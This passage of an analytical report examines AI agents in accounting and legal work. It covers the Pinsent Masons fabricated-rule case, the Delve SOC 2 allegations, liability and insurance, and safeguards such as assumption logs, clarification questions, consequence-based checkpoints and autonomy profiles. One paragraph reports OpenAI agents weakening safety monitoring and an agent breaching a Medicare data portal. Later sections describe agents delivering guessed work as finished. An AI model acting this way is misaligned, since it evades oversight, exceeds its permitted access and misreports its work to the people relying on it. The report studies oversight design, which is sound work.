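The best-documented case comes from insolvency, where licensed practitioners, many of them accountants, manage or wind up failing companies. In the High Court judgment *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* of 22 May, Mullen (2026) described how the law firm Pinsent Masons twice misled the court after a junior solicitor relied on an AI chatbot.

An insolvency practitioner was moving to a new firm, and Pinsent Masons asked the court to transfer his cases to a colleague and release him from liability for his past work on them. On 20 March the judge asked what power the court had to release a liquidator. The Insolvency Act leaves that decision to a government minister when a court removes a liquidator, but courts had sometimes granted release anyway, and opinions differed on whether they had the power to.

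The junior solicitor put the question to a chatbot that the firm was piloting. It produced a false version of rule 12.37(5) that gave the court an express power to order release. The real rule only restricts who may apply when one of the outgoing office-holders is an administrator. When the junior asked for the exact wording, the chatbot repeated the invented text, but added that it was not fully confident of it and that the junior should check the government's legislation website.

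The junior then reported the power to a senior associate as a finding, without mentioning AI or the warning. The senior associate had once looked for such a power and found none. That doubt was correct, but the associate assumed the junior had found something new. What happened on 30 March, the day the letter went to court, shows how little two approvals can add:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
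| Shortly after noon | The junior sent the draft letter to the senior associate and the partner |
| 1.10 pm | The partner, who had not checked the rule, replied that it looked "good to go" |
| 2.10 pm | The senior associate approved it after a cursory look, because the partner had already checked it |
| 2.27 pm | The junior asked the chatbot for the exact rule again; it repeated the invented text and strongly recommended checking it |
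| 2.42 pm | The chatbot advised quoting the verified rule or, failing that, presenting the text as a paraphrase |
| 2.51 pm | The junior sent the letter for filing without the quotation marks, but still introduced the text as the wording of the rule |

The chatbot had flagged uncertainty several times, but only to the junior, and most of the warnings came after both supervisors had approved the letter. The version that reached the court also differed slightly from the one they had approved. Each reviewer assumed someone else had done the checking, although looking up one rule would have taken a few minutes. The firm's AI policy warned of fabricated output and required a qualified person to check all client work produced with AI.

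The judge looked up the rule and told the firm that the text did not exist. The junior pasted the real rule into the chatbot, which now correctly answered that the wording was not in it and that the honest course was to withdraw the claim. The junior instead asked for a justification, partly by pasting in messages from the senior associate, who believed the text had summarised real research. In its second letter, the firm told the court that the text summarised several provisions and that nobody had meant it as a quotation. The partner did not see this letter before it went out.

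Mullen could not accept that explanation. The judge publicly admonished the firm, the partner and the senior associate, and left further action to the Solicitors Regulation Authority, to which the firm had already referred itself. Pinsent Masons agreed to pay its former clients' extra costs. The judge considered contempt proceedings against the junior, who is not named in the judgment, but thought them disproportionate. The judge's findings of fact were not final, because the junior had given no evidence. The judge accepted that neither supervisor had meant to mislead the court, and said that a frank explanation and an apology after the first letter might have ended the matter, with the firm paying the costs.

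The case fails the first test because the AI was a chatbot answering questions. Two checkpoints existed, and neither worked. The case comes closer than any other to meeting the third test, because an invented rule appeared to settle an open legal question and neither the supervisors nor the court could see that anyone had doubted it. However, a person hid that doubt. If an agent had researched, drafted and filed the letter alone, the same warnings might have gone unread in an activity log.

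### Compliance reports in bulk

Companies that store other people's data often need a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountancy firm examines their security controls and gives an opinion on them. Delve, an American start-up, sold software that was supposed to use AI agents to get companies through this process in days. In March 2026, anonymous customers who had compared notes alleged that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions itself and that accountancy firms signed them without real review (DeepDelver, *Delve*, 2026). According to Corporate Compliance Insights' summary of the allegations, 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports were nearly identical.

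Delve denies this. It says that it does not issue compliance reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions and that the supposedly fake evidence was standard templates, according to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, told customers and critics that the posts mixed fabricated claims with selected screenshots and data taken out of context, The Tech (2026) reported.

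The accusers are anonymous and have a grievance, and their account also reflects badly on them. The author's company knew its new security policies were inaccurate but adopted them anyway because it had no time to rewrite them. The author also describes ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, and a public web page that listed the company's security measures before the company had done any of the work.

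If the allegations are true, the case has little to do with AI agents. DeepDelver calls the product practically devoid of AI and says it consists mostly of pre-filled forms. One exception was a chatbot, which rated the evidence on the platform insufficient more than half the time when the author used it. As at Pinsent Masons, the software produced a warning and the work went ahead anyway. The missing safeguard would be the auditor's independent judgement, the checkpoint that gives a SOC 2 report its value. The third test does not apply because the accusation is one of fabrication.

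Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reports that the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, has found some firms relying too heavily on compliance platforms. In May 2026 it alerted its peer reviewers, the accountants who inspect other firms' work, to the problem. They now check how a firm uses such platforms and whether its timelines are realistic. If something seems wrong, they may compare several SOC 2 files, often about five, from different partners.

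Comparing files from different clients can expose problems that are hard to see in any one report. Testing 25 laptops at a company with 60 employees would seem reasonable, but an auditor who also tests 25 at a company with 2,000 employees and describes the risks in identical words probably didn't consider either company's circumstances. The same comparison could expose an agent that applies one unflagged interpretation to every client. A firm that fails such a review may receive a deficiency in its peer review report and have to change its quality controls or pay an outsider to examine its finished work.

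### Licences lost, and for what

One legal professional has been struck off in a case that involved AI. Abhishek Kumar, a foreign lawyer registered in England, was before the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal (2026) because of a criminal conviction for knowingly employing someone whose immigration status barred them from the job. Kumar's written defence cited fabricated or unsupported legal authorities produced by generative AI, which led to further charges. Legal Futures' *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT* reports that the tribunal would have struck Kumar off for either the conviction or the citations alone, and calls the case the tribunal's first on AI hallucinations.

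The known AI-related sanctions in accounting are for cheating in tests. The Irish Times' *KPMG partner in Australia fined over using AI to pass AI test* (2026) reported that KPMG Australia fined a partner A$10,000 for uploading training materials to an AI tool to answer questions in an internal course on AI. The firm had caught more than two dozen staff using AI in internal exams that financial year. In Britain, a disciplinary tribunal found that a student member of a tax body had broken its rules by using generative AI in a business tax exam, according to Tax Adviser's *Disciplinary reports* (2026). These cases are about honesty and provide little evidence about the risks of using AI in client work.

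| Case | Agent over several steps? | Checkpoint | Ambiguity settled silently? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte Australia | Unclear | Present but ineffective | No, invented sources | Refund of about 22 per cent |
| Pinsent Masons | No, a chatbot | Two approvals, both ineffective | Partly; a person left out the AI's warnings | Admonishment, referral to the regulator, costs |
| Delve (disputed) | Advertised, but customers saw little AI | Allegedly a rubber stamp | No, alleged fabrication | Damage to its reputation; closer checks on firms that issue SOC 2 reports |
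| Kumar | No sign of one | None known | No, invented authorities | Struck off; the conviction alone was enough |
| KPMG Australia partner | No | Not applicable | No | A$10,000 fine from the firm |

The clearest incidents involving agents come from outside finance. ABC News reported in October 2026 that two OpenAI agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. Information Age reported in November that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June and that the government did not learn of it until September.

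An auditor could nevertheless lose a licence over an agent's choice under existing rules. In the United States the route would look like this:

1. An agent settles a doubtful point, such as when a client earned $8 million of revenue, and the audit team relies on the result without gathering the evidence that would decide it.
2. An inspection, a correction to the published accounts or a tip-off brings the point to light.
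3. The PCAOB asks whether the partner had sufficient evidence, took due care and kept a complete file. It does not have to establish why the agent chose as it did.
4. The PCAOB can fine the partner or bar them from auditing listed companies. The state board that issued the partner's accounting licence can then suspend or revoke it in separate proceedings.

A case without AI shows how the third step works. On 18 December 2025 the PCAOB announced a settlement with an auditor who had authorised four audit reports without gathering sufficient evidence or obtaining the required second partner's approval, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin*. The auditor had also failed to complete the files on time and had improperly altered one after receiving notice about the audit. An agent's unflagged choice could easily lead to insufficient evidence and files that aren't completed on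 time. If nobody recorded why the revenue belonged to December, the file is incomplete even if December was correct.

Such charges are common. Accounting Today reported that failures of documentation and of due care each appeared in 48 per cent of the PCAOB's 2025 actions alleging breaches of auditing standards. Both audit cases that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began that year involved auditors' independence from their clients.

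### Why the absence of sanctions proves little

Audit enforcement in the United States fell sharply in 2025 as agents were spreading. The PCAOB finalised 28 auditing cases that year before its chair left in July and only five afterwards, according to Cornerstone Research. It imposed more than 98 per cent of the year's $17.6 million in penalties before the chair left. If the PCAOB continues to bring so few cases, it is unlikely to bring many about agents.

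Discipline is also slow, even in a simple case about one exam. The tax student sat the exam in November 2024, the tribunal held its hearings in June 2025, and the professional magazine reported the result at the end of January 2026, almost 15 months after the exam. If an agent posted a wrong entry in the June 2026 accounts, an auditor might not see it until 2027, and a tribunal might not hear the case until years later.

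Some misconduct never reaches a regulator. Australia's corporate regulator said audit firms need not report misconduct of the kind found at KPMG, because the individual partner must report it to the professional body. The regulator had confirmed the incident with the firm but was waiting for that body to begin proceedings. This arrangement would work even less well for an agent's unflagged choice, since a partner cannot report a decision they do not know the agent made.

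The type of error matters most in determining which cases become known. Rudge and the High Court judge both caught fabrications, which anyone with access to a library or a legal database can check. An agent that records a genuine December invoice in the wrong year leaves no false reference to find. The public record is therefore likely to over-represent fabrications relative to bad judgements, and the lack of known cases of bad judgement should only slightly reduce anyone's estimate of how often agents make them.

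### Who pays for a wrong figure

Suppose a British accountancy firm uses an agent to prepare a client's accounts. The agent counts a £45,000 invoice as this year's revenue, although the client did the work the following January, and does not flag the choice. The accounts show a profit of £175,000 instead of £130,000. A partner signs them off, a bank relies on them to lend the client £300,000, and the client fails with £200,000 of the loan unpaid.

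The agent cannot pay, because it owns nothing and is not a legal person. The partner who signed may face a complaint to their professional body, but the bank would normally claim money from the firm.

To win, the bank must first show that the firm owed it a duty of care. In *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords decided that auditors do not owe one to every investor who relies on published accounts. A lender's claim is much stronger if the firm knew that the accounts were going to that lender for that loan. The bank must then show that the firm was careless and that the carelessness caused the loss. If the bank would also have lent £300,000 on a profit of £130,000, the wrong figure did not cause the loss and the firm owes nothing.

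English courts award damages for a wrong accounting treatment. In 2021 the Supreme Court held Grant Thornton liable for wrongly advising Manchester Building Society that it could use hedge accounting, which keeps swings in the value of certain contracts out of reported profit. The damages were halved because the society was also at fault. The case did not involve AI, but a client who switched off an agent's checkpoints to meet a deadline might face a similar reduction.

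The firm may try to recover its loss from the vendor that supplied the agent. Software contracts commonly limit the vendor's liability to about a year's fees. If the firm pays £24,000 a year, that limit would cover 12 per cent of the £200,000. English courts can refuse to enforce an unreasonable limit in a vendor's standard terms, but the vendor can also argue that the firm agreed to review the agent's output. Anthropic, for example, makes users of its finance agents responsible for doing this before anyone relies on the output. A firm that let the agent finish the accounts alone would have to explain why it skipped that review.

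Delve similarly defends itself by saying that the auditors are responsible for the opinions. IANS Research warns that if the certifications are flawed, the companies that relied on them may face liability and regulatory trouble. Responsibility could therefore pass from the software company to the auditor, and then to a customer who only accepted a report.

That leaves the firm's insurer. Professional indemnity insurance usually covers careless mistakes, including those a firm makes with software. But under Britain's Insurance Act 2015 a business must disclose the facts that would affect an insurer's decision to cover it. Suppose the firm paid a premium of £20,000 and carelessly failed to mention that agents finish accounts without review, and the insurer would otherwise have charged £25,000. The insurer may reduce the payout in the same proportion:

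£200,000 × (20,000 ÷ 25,000) = £160,000

The firm would have to pay the other £40,000 itself. If it had deliberately or recklessly hidden its use of agents, the insurer could refuse to pay anything.

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI altogether. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies, though those policies rarely cover professional mistakes anyway. The insurer W. R. Berkley has written a broader clause for professional and directors' liability policies, which excludes claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI. In Britain, ICAEW sets minimum terms for its member firms' policies, which should make it harder for insurers to add such a clause.

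An insurer that relies on an exclusion, even one this broad, normally has to prove that it applies. If the firm's records do not show whether a person or the agent made the unflagged choice to put the bill in December, the insurer may struggle to prove that AI caused the error. Poor records would then help the firm's insurance claim, but they would also make it harder for the firm to defend itself against the bank.

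### Blaming the person who signed

It seems unfair to punish someone for a choice they could not see. The partner in this example saw a December invoice and a matching December entry. The Pinsent Masons supervisors could make a similar complaint, since they did not know the junior had used AI.

Mullen accepted that the supervisors did not know, but still held them accountable. Solicitors remain answerable for work that others do on their behalf. The supervisors could have checked the wording just as easily whether it came from a chatbot, a textbook or a trainee, because the letter gave the rule's number and the rule was free to read online.

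The objection is much stronger for the December bill, because the partner had nothing to look up. Negligence law partly answers it by requiring only reasonable care, so a partner who reviewed the accounts competently and still could not have found the error may not be liable. But if nobody was careless, no one has to compensate the bank, which had even less chance than the partner of discovering the agent's choice.

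A better answer is to look at the earlier decision to let the agent post revenue without recording the delivery date it had assumed. Whoever at the firm made that decision could have seen the danger without knowing anything about this particular bill. Punishing only the reviewer encourages the firm to find someone else to sign. If the firm and the manager who set up the process are held responsible, they have a reason to demand that the vendor make the agent flag its assumptions.

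This argument has limits. A sole practitioner who buys an agent, sets it up and signs the accounts is both the manager and the reviewer. A signatory who knows that an agent did the work can also refuse to sign until someone lists the agent's assumptions, so being unable to see a choice is a weaker excuse for a signatory who never asked what choices there were.

### How trust fails

People's actions after an AI error are better evidence of trust than their survey answers. The High Court normally decides applications like Pinsent Masons' on paper, in between other work. After one invented rule, the judge doubted whether the rest of the file was reliable and ordered sworn statements about whether AI had produced any of it, which it had not. The clients hired another law firm, which submitted an agreed order on 7 May. The judge had no concerns about the new solicitors and approved the transfer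 the next day, in slightly different terms. The clients, whom the judge called blameless, had lost several weeks over a usually routine application.

Mullen also explained that the lapse was so serious because these applications have no opposing side to point out a mistake, so the court depends on the solicitor's honesty and care. Monthly accounts and closed money-laundering alerts are in much the same position, since the people who rely on them rarely have an opponent checking the work.

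In the Delve affair, customers trusted too easily. DeepDelver says the price fell from $15,000 to $6,000 during the sales process, with a second certification and a 200-hour security test included. DeepDelver's company saw warning signs but bought the product, largely because well-known start-ups already used it. The company's own customers would then have trusted the report because an accountancy firm had signed it. If the allegations are right, hundreds of companies passed around almost the same document, and nobody compared the copies until a spreadsheet leaked. Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, later removed it from its programme, although one of the founders publicly described this as "parting ways", according to The Tech.

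ACCA, which The Irish Times calls the world's largest accounting body, scrapped remote exams in late 2025 because its safeguards could not keep up with cheating methods. Employers and clients rely on ACCA's exams as proof that an accountant can do the work unaided, and a reviewer who passed with AI's help may be unable to catch an agent's mistakes.

Survey results are less consistent. Most of the finance leaders in Sage's survey said they would reject even a very accurate tool that could not explain itself, yet almost half of the people Medius surveyed said their teams often act on AI recommendations without reviewing them. The two companies asked different people different questions, so the answers may not contradict each other. But it is easier to say in a survey that one would reject a useful tool than to turn it off at month-end and do the work by hand.

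Experiments are more informative because they record a decision. The auditors in Commerford and colleagues' study discounted an AI's evidence against a client's figures, protecting themselves from the wrong danger. The Pinsent Masons supervisors made the opposite mistake and readily accepted AI output, but they believed a colleague had written it. People can adjust their trust in AI only when they know it did the work, and in both the Deloitte and Pinsent Masons cases, readers learned of the AI's role after the errors had come to light.

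## Which safeguards bring the important choices back to a person?

An accountant can often settle the December bill with one phone call if someone points out that the delivery date is missing. Safeguards against unflagged assumptions differ mainly in who or what has to notice the gap. Some rely on the agent to recognise its own assumption. Others send certain items to a person regardless of the agent's judgement, or give the work to a separate reviewer. Researchers have tested few of these safeguards on accounts or compliance alerts, so much of the evidence comes from customer service, database queries and engineering.

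### Listing assumptions so that later steps cite them

*Solver Agent* (Morgensztern, Fierro Cota and Mininno, 2026) describes an AI system for theoretical physics calculations that records its reasoning as it works. Before it derives anything, the main agent must write down how it interprets the problem. If there is more than one reasonable interpretation, the agent must record the one it chose as a separate entry. Every later step lists the entries it relies on, and an entry that turns out to be wrong stays visible beside its replacement.

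An accounting agent could keep the same kind of record:

| Label | What the agent recorded | Rests on |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | The team finished the work in December; no delivery note on file | – |
| A2 | The company controls the new computer system | – |
| E1 | $45,000 of revenue in December | A1 |
| E2 | $20,000 charge for the system this year | A2 |
| R1 | Profit of $175,000 in the report to the bank | E1, E2 |

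If the project manager says that the team finished in January, software can follow the citations from A1 and find the wrong entry and the wrong figure in the bank's report. The correction also stays in the record, so an agent that reruns the close starts from the right date instead of guessing again. A reviewer with ten minutes can read the two assumptions and skip the activity log.

Morgensztern and colleagues used their system to obtain new results, but they did not compare it with the same system without the record, so nobody knows how many hidden choices the method reveals. They acknowledge that its main weakness is that the system may not detect that it made a choice, and reviewers cannot examine an assumption that was never written down. A separate model checks for assumptions the main agent missed, though it can miss them too. This weakness could be serious, since the research agents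 that Wen and colleagues tested often showed no sign of having detected a gap.

A list can also be too long. If an agent records 400 assumptions, including one about the box of pens, the reviewer has to search for the important ones, as in an activity log. Sorting the list by effect on the accounts would help. In the example with three open items, the bill and the system would come before the payment to the customer, because that payment does not change profit.

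### Showing the readings the agent did not take

A reviewer who reads "assumed December delivery" still has to work out what would change if the assumption were wrong. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif et al., 2026) proposes showing the alternatives and their results after the agent has finished. In its example, a teacher asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for 50 children and six adults. The agent assumes that all the children live in the state, and the teacher finds out at the door that there is a surcharge. The price was correct for the question as asked, so checking it against the aquarium's website would not have helped.

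The researchers tested the idea on 48 people who knew some statistics. Each person gave an estimate for a research question, such as whether having children affects how often people have affairs, then saw results described as an AI's and estimated again. For one question, participants saw a single analysis, always the one with the lowest or highest result among nine defensible analyses. For another, they saw three or all nine analyses side by side.

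The study measured how far people moved towards an extreme result:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (displayed result − first estimate)

Someone who starts at 10, sees a result of 20 and ends at 16 has moved 60% of the way towards the result, giving it a weight of 0.6. Showing people several analyses lowered the weight by about 0.28 on average, which would change that person's final estimate from 16 to about 13. The benefit is probably smaller in ordinary use, because an agent's single answer is not always the most extreme one.

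People rarely thought of alternatives unaided. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 48 participants what they would try next, only six named a specific change to the analysis. This supports the suspicion that a reviewer looking at a December invoice and a December entry will not consider January.

The display added about 138 seconds to each review and made the task feel harder. If 60 of a day's 1,200 items involve a real choice, using the display for those items adds 2.3 hours of work, which two reviewers could handle. Using it for all 1,200 would add 46 hours. The display therefore helps most when something has already picked out the items that need it.

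There can also be too many alternatives to review. Three open items gave eight sets of books, but 20 items with two readings each would give more than a million. Showing nine analyses instead of three seemed to bring only modest gains, though the study was too small to measure them well. A bank lending to the company in the example might learn enough from three profit figures: the agent's own, the lowest defensible one ($90,000) and the highest ($175,000).

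People constructed the alternatives in this study. An agent would have to generate them itself, and it can't do that for a choice it did not identify.

### Asking better questions

A question before the agent acts is cheaper than a correction afterwards, if it is the right question. One approach is to choose questions by how much they should reduce uncertainty about what the user wants. If an agent thinks a bill has a 90 per cent chance of belonging to December and a 10 per cent chance of belonging to January, its uncertainty, measured as entropy, is

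−0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits

Asking for the delivery date removes all the uncertainty, so its expected information gain is 0.47 bits, compared with zero for asking for the customer's postcode.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to ask questions on an agent's behalf. Working out the expected gain over every possible goal would take too long, so they scored each question after a simulated user had answered it:

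Reward = [log P(goal, given the answer) − log P(goal, before the question)] ÷ length of the goal

P is the probability the model assigns to the user's true goal, which the researchers know during training. If an answer raises the typical probability of each piece of the goal from 50 to 60 per cent, the reward is ln (0.6 ÷ 0.5), or 0.18. Asking no question earns zero, and a question that only adds distracting text can earn a negative reward.

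The trained model raised the average success rate of five agents doing retail and airline customer service from 23.6 to 27.3 per cent. It asked 1.2 questions per task but added only 0.3 steps overall, because some answers saved the agent from fruitless work. A larger model without this training asked more than twice as many questions and did not improve the success rate. Results improved with more questions up to a point, then levelled off or declined.

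Questions that a language model judges to be good can evidently be useless to the agent. The experiment also tested a reward based on such judgements, and one agent succeeded in 13.2 per cent of tasks with the resulting questions, compared with 15.4 per cent with no questions and 17.8 per cent with questions rewarded for information gain.

These success rates are low because the agents were weak. Even when the researchers gave that agent the user's full intentions at the start, it succeeded in only 18 per cent of tasks. The result is useful for comparing ways of asking, but is little help in estimating how much a current agent would benefit from asking.

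Information gain also doesn't account for the amount of money at stake. If an agent considers two accounts equally likely for a box of pens, asking about the pens gains one bit of information, more than twice as much as asking about the $45,000 bill. A company would need to combine the method with the earlier rule, which weighs the expected loss against the cost of interrupting someone.

#### Doubt about the action and doubt about the request

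An agent can be confident in a step but unsure of the instruction behind it. For example, if the team delivered the work in December, the revenue clearly belongs in December, and an agent asked only how confident it is in that entry may well answer 95 per cent. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026), the agent reports one number at every step for its confidence in the action and another for its uncertainty about whether the request is complete. When that uncertainty reaches a set threshold, software makes the agent ask for clarification, however confident it is in the action.

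Matsnev tested this with five models on simulated household tasks and online shopping, where half the requests left something out. On the household tasks, a combined score for asking when, and only when, necessary was 73 per cent higher than with a single confidence figure. The method needs no training and works with commercial models. But the agent still reports both numbers itself, and Matsnev notes that agents tend to be overconfident.

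#### Always asking is worse than asking selectively

*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, November 2026) compared five strategies for GPT-5.4 on three sets of ambiguous requests. The table shows the results for database queries, the set closest to finance work. A conversation is clean if it contains no wrong assumption and no repeated or irrelevant question.

| Strategy | Wrong assumptions per conversation | Repeated questions per conversation | Clean conversations | Correct in the end |
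|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.89 | 0.03 | 36% | 66% |
| Asks itself whether it needs to ask | 0.84 | 0.07 | 37% | 67% |
| Compares several of its own readings and asks if they differ enough | 0.82 | 0.02 | 36% | 69% |
| Follows instructions written from past mistakes | 0.68 | 0.09 | 45% | 69% |
| Asks whenever it detects ambiguity | 0.34 | 0.99 | 17% | 62% |

Asking at every sign of ambiguity removed more than half of the wrong assumptions, but the model also repeated about one question per conversation and asked many irrelevant ones. Sometimes it only asked for confirmation of something it had already inferred correctly. This approach did better on requests for charts, where 30 per cent of conversations were clean, compared with 32 per cent under the instructions written from past mistakes.

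To write those instructions, the researchers had an AI coding tool look for recurring errors in 600 conversations. An accounting firm could do something similar with its own corrections at little cost. The improvement is modest, though, since more than half of the conversations still contained at least one mistake.

Comparing several of the model's own interpretations barely helped, probably because a model tends to default to the best-known meaning each time. Its interpretations then agree even when the user meant something else.

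The test differs from office work in two ways that affect how well asking appears to work. Every request was ambiguous, so the results don't show how often each strategy would interrupt someone whose request was clear. Dutta and colleagues also used a simulated user who corrected every wrong assumption, whereas an accountant who receives balanced books may not know there is anything to correct.

#### Forty-five questions about complete instructions

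An engineering study shows that asking questions can have drawbacks when most instructions are complete. Yang and Wang (2026), in *From Topology-Optimization Brief to Solver-Checked Release*, gave agents 50 written briefs for mechanical parts. The agents had to turn each brief into a precise specification, or decline if the part could not work.

| Agent and what it could do | Right outcomes out of 50 | Wrong specifications delivered as finished | Questions asked |
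|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, text only | 37 | 1 | – |
| Codex with design tools | 44 | 6 | – |
| Codex with tools and questions | 50 | 0 | 59 |
| Codex with tools, and questions only about values it had marked as assumed | 47 | 3 | 6 |
| Claude Code with tools and questions | 46 | 4 | 7 |

With the tools, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was right more often, but it also delivered more wrong work as finished. Five of its six wrong specifications contained a guess about a missing fact. Codex got all six right when it was allowed to ask questions. However, 45 of its 59 questions were about 26 briefs that were already complete. Yang and Wang did not check whether the briefs contained the answers to these questions, so some of the 45 may have been reasonable.

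At the earlier figure of $40 per interruption, the limited version's six questions would cost $240 and produce three more right outcomes than asking no questions. The other 53 questions would cost $2,120 and produce another three, or about $707 per additional right outcome. That is worth paying to avoid a wrong $45,000 revenue entry, but far too much to avoid a wrong entry for a box of pens. The calculation is rough because a difference of three outcomes out of 50 could be luck.

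All the answers came instantly from a stored set of correct facts, so Yang and Wang treat 50 out of 50 as an upper limit. Real engineers would take longer and sometimes be wrong. Asking questions would not have prevented every error, because two of the four wrong specifications from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mixed up units that the brief had stated.

### Placing checkpoints by consequence

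Unlike lists, maps and questions, which depend largely on the agent noticing something, a checkpoint set by size, reversibility and legal effect stops a £60,000 payment whether the agent is 60 or 99 per cent confident. This matters because an agent that resolves an ambiguity without flagging it is often confident, and because the models that Liu and colleagues tested were no more careful when the stakes were higher.

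Take the company with £4 million in profit and a materiality of £200,000. Its agent produces 1,000 items in a monthly close, most of them journal entries and a few of them payments or tax filings. The company could sort them like this:

| Route | What goes there | Items | Items a person checks | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | Payments, filings and anything else that is hard to undo or has legal effect | 20 | 20 | 10 | 3.3 |
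| Approved | Other entries of £20,000 or more | 40 | 40 | 10 | 6.7 |
| Sampled | Reversible entries from £1,000 to £20,000 | 340 | 68 | 3 | 3.4 |
| Automatic | Reversible entries under £1,000 that a written policy covers | 600 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 128 | | 13.4 |

Spending three minutes on every item would take 50 hours. The sorted version takes about a quarter of that and gives each large or irreversible item more than three times as long.

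The £20,000 limit should also apply to the combined value of small entries that depend on the same choice, so that a person approves the treatment once if they exceed it together. Suppose 150 of these entries are phones and laptops that cost £800 on average, and the agent has to decide whether they are assets or expenses. Each one is trivial, but together they come to £120,000, more than half of materiality. Approving the treatment adds ten minutes and brings the total time to 13.6 hours. The software must be able to group entries by the choice behind them, which is another reason to have entries cite their assumptions.

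Sampling remains the weak part. Suppose the agent misreads a rule and gets 17 of the 340 entries routed to sampling wrong. Each entry has a one in five chance of being sampled, so the chance that the sample includes at least one error is 1 − 0.8¹⁷, or about 98 per cent. If the reviewer recognises only one in ten such errors, because the entry agrees with its invoice, the chance of finding any falls to 1 − 0.98¹⁷, or 29 per cent.

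An approval step can fail for the same reason. A £45,000 December bill would go to a person because of its size, but that person may see a matching invoice and approve it. For revenue near the end of a period, the company could make the delivery date a required field, with a link to the document that proves it. To post the entry, the agent would then have to find the evidence or leave a visible gap. It might still link the wrong document, as models often did in the FinBalance test, but a reviewer can check one link in a minute.

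No published trial compares checkpoints placed this way with checkpoints based on confidence, so the argument rests on reasoning and on evidence that agents judge their own errors badly. The thresholds are also a matter of judgement. A bill for £19,500 has only a one in five chance of being seen by a person, and an agent could bring a bill below the limit by posting it in two parts.

### Permissions for an agent that handles alerts

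A bank cannot sort money-laundering alerts by payment size alone, since criminals know to keep payments small. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft from September, offers a fuller way to set an agent's permissions. Hsu is a former acting US Comptroller of the Currency, the official who supervises national banks. A profile states how much the agent does alone, where it may work, which actions it may and may not take, and which controls contain it.

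The draft defines five levels of autonomy, from T0 to T4. Its example for T3 is an agent that monitors trading. Applied to money-laundering alerts, the levels would look roughly like this:

| Level | What the agent may do with an alert | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Read the file and summarise it | Decides, and closes or escalates the alert |
| T1 | Carry out one requested step, such as drafting a note | Asks for each step |
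| T2 | Work through the whole alert and propose closing it | Approves every closure |
| T3 | Close low-scoring alerts with written reasons, and escalate on set triggers | Decides the escalated alerts |
| T4 | Close alerts within limits that software enforces | Learns of the result afterwards |

Hsu and colleagues also sort actions into 12 classes, mostly by how easily someone can reverse them. Drafting a report of suspicious activity is fully reversible, closing a case is semi-reversible, and filing the report is irreversible and has legal effect. A bank could therefore let one agent read files, draft reports and close simple alerts, but never file a report. "Semi-reversible" is perhaps too generous for a closed alert, because the bank can reopen it at any time but nobody has a reason to.

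The catering company's cash deposits show why the triggers matter. A T3 agent that escalates only when its confidence is low would probably have closed that alert, while a trigger for conflicting documents would have sent it to a person. Such triggers catch only the conflicts someone anticipated, and too many triggers would fill the queue again.

The draft's most useful rule is that an agent does not count as T2 just because its software asks for approval. The approval log has to show that people take time over the proposals and sometimes edit or reject them. If they accept everything by reflex, the agent is working at T3, and the bank should treat it that way. Hsu and colleagues add that a well-designed T4 agent with a tested way of stopping safely may be less dangerous than a T3 agent whose human backup has stopped paying attention.

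Profiles have a particular use in the United States, where the federal banking agencies left generative and agentic AI out of their April 2026 guidance on model risk. Banks there must rely on their broader risk management. But the draft reports no trial of the profiles, and a bank would have to do considerable work to prepare and test them.

### Owners, limits and separate duties

Permissions offer little protection if nobody can tell which agent acted or who set its limits. ACCA's *The Agentic Shift* (December 2026) calls for each agent to have its own identity, limits and a named owner, and for the people who configure agents to be separate from those who approve. Similar controls have long applied to staff and computer accounts. If the finance manager who has to close the books by Friday can also raise the approval limit from £20,000 to £200,000, they will probably do so when time is short,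 bypassing the checkpoint.

An agent's written limits can differ from its actual ones. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a policy that lets an agent only read data, while its login also lets it change data. They propose recording such conflicts and testing what the agent can actually do. They also propose tying an agent's approval to its exact model, software, tools and login, so that a significant change to any of these requires a new test.

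Several agents can together bypass a separation of duties that each one follows. If one agent looks up a supplier's bank details, another prepares the payment and a third submits it, the group can pay a supplier even though no single agent can, so the bank has to test them as a group. Scale makes this harder. The draft cites a report by the American bank BNY that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on its internal platform. If the platform's standard login gives too much access, every agent built with that login will have too much access.

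These controls are relatively cheap for a large firm, which already manages logins and approvals for its staff. A sole practitioner has nobody to separate duties with and might need an outside accountant to approve the limits. The controls govern what an agent may do but not how it reads a document, so an agent with the right login, an attentive owner and sensible limits can still post the January work to December.

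### A second model as reviewer

A model can review all 1,000 items without getting bored, and the FRC lists using one as a reviewer among its ways to improve an audit tool's output. A model can also look for problems that fixed rules miss. In Yang and Wang's study, rules caught 145 of 148 planted faults of the kinds they were written for, but only 21 of 226 faults that changed what the engineer had asked for. Codex delivered six wrong specifications without asking questions, and all six had passed every rule. Accounting software that checks debits against credits has much the same limitation.

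The best figures on how well models find problems in financial documents come from FinBalance, where six models missed a fifth of the planted contradictions while preparing accounts and did much worse on the timing of revenue. Newer models that only had to review might do better. Review adds less when the first agent has already asked its questions. Yang and Wang added a step in which the agent checked pictures of its design, which raised Claude Code's correct outcomes from 46 to 47, while Codex had no wrong outcomes left to correct.

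The larger risk is that both models misread a document in the same way. Suppose an agent misreads 50 of 1,000 items, and a second model working alone would also misread 50:

| | Mistakes are independent | The second model shares 60 per cent of the misreadings |
|---|---|---|
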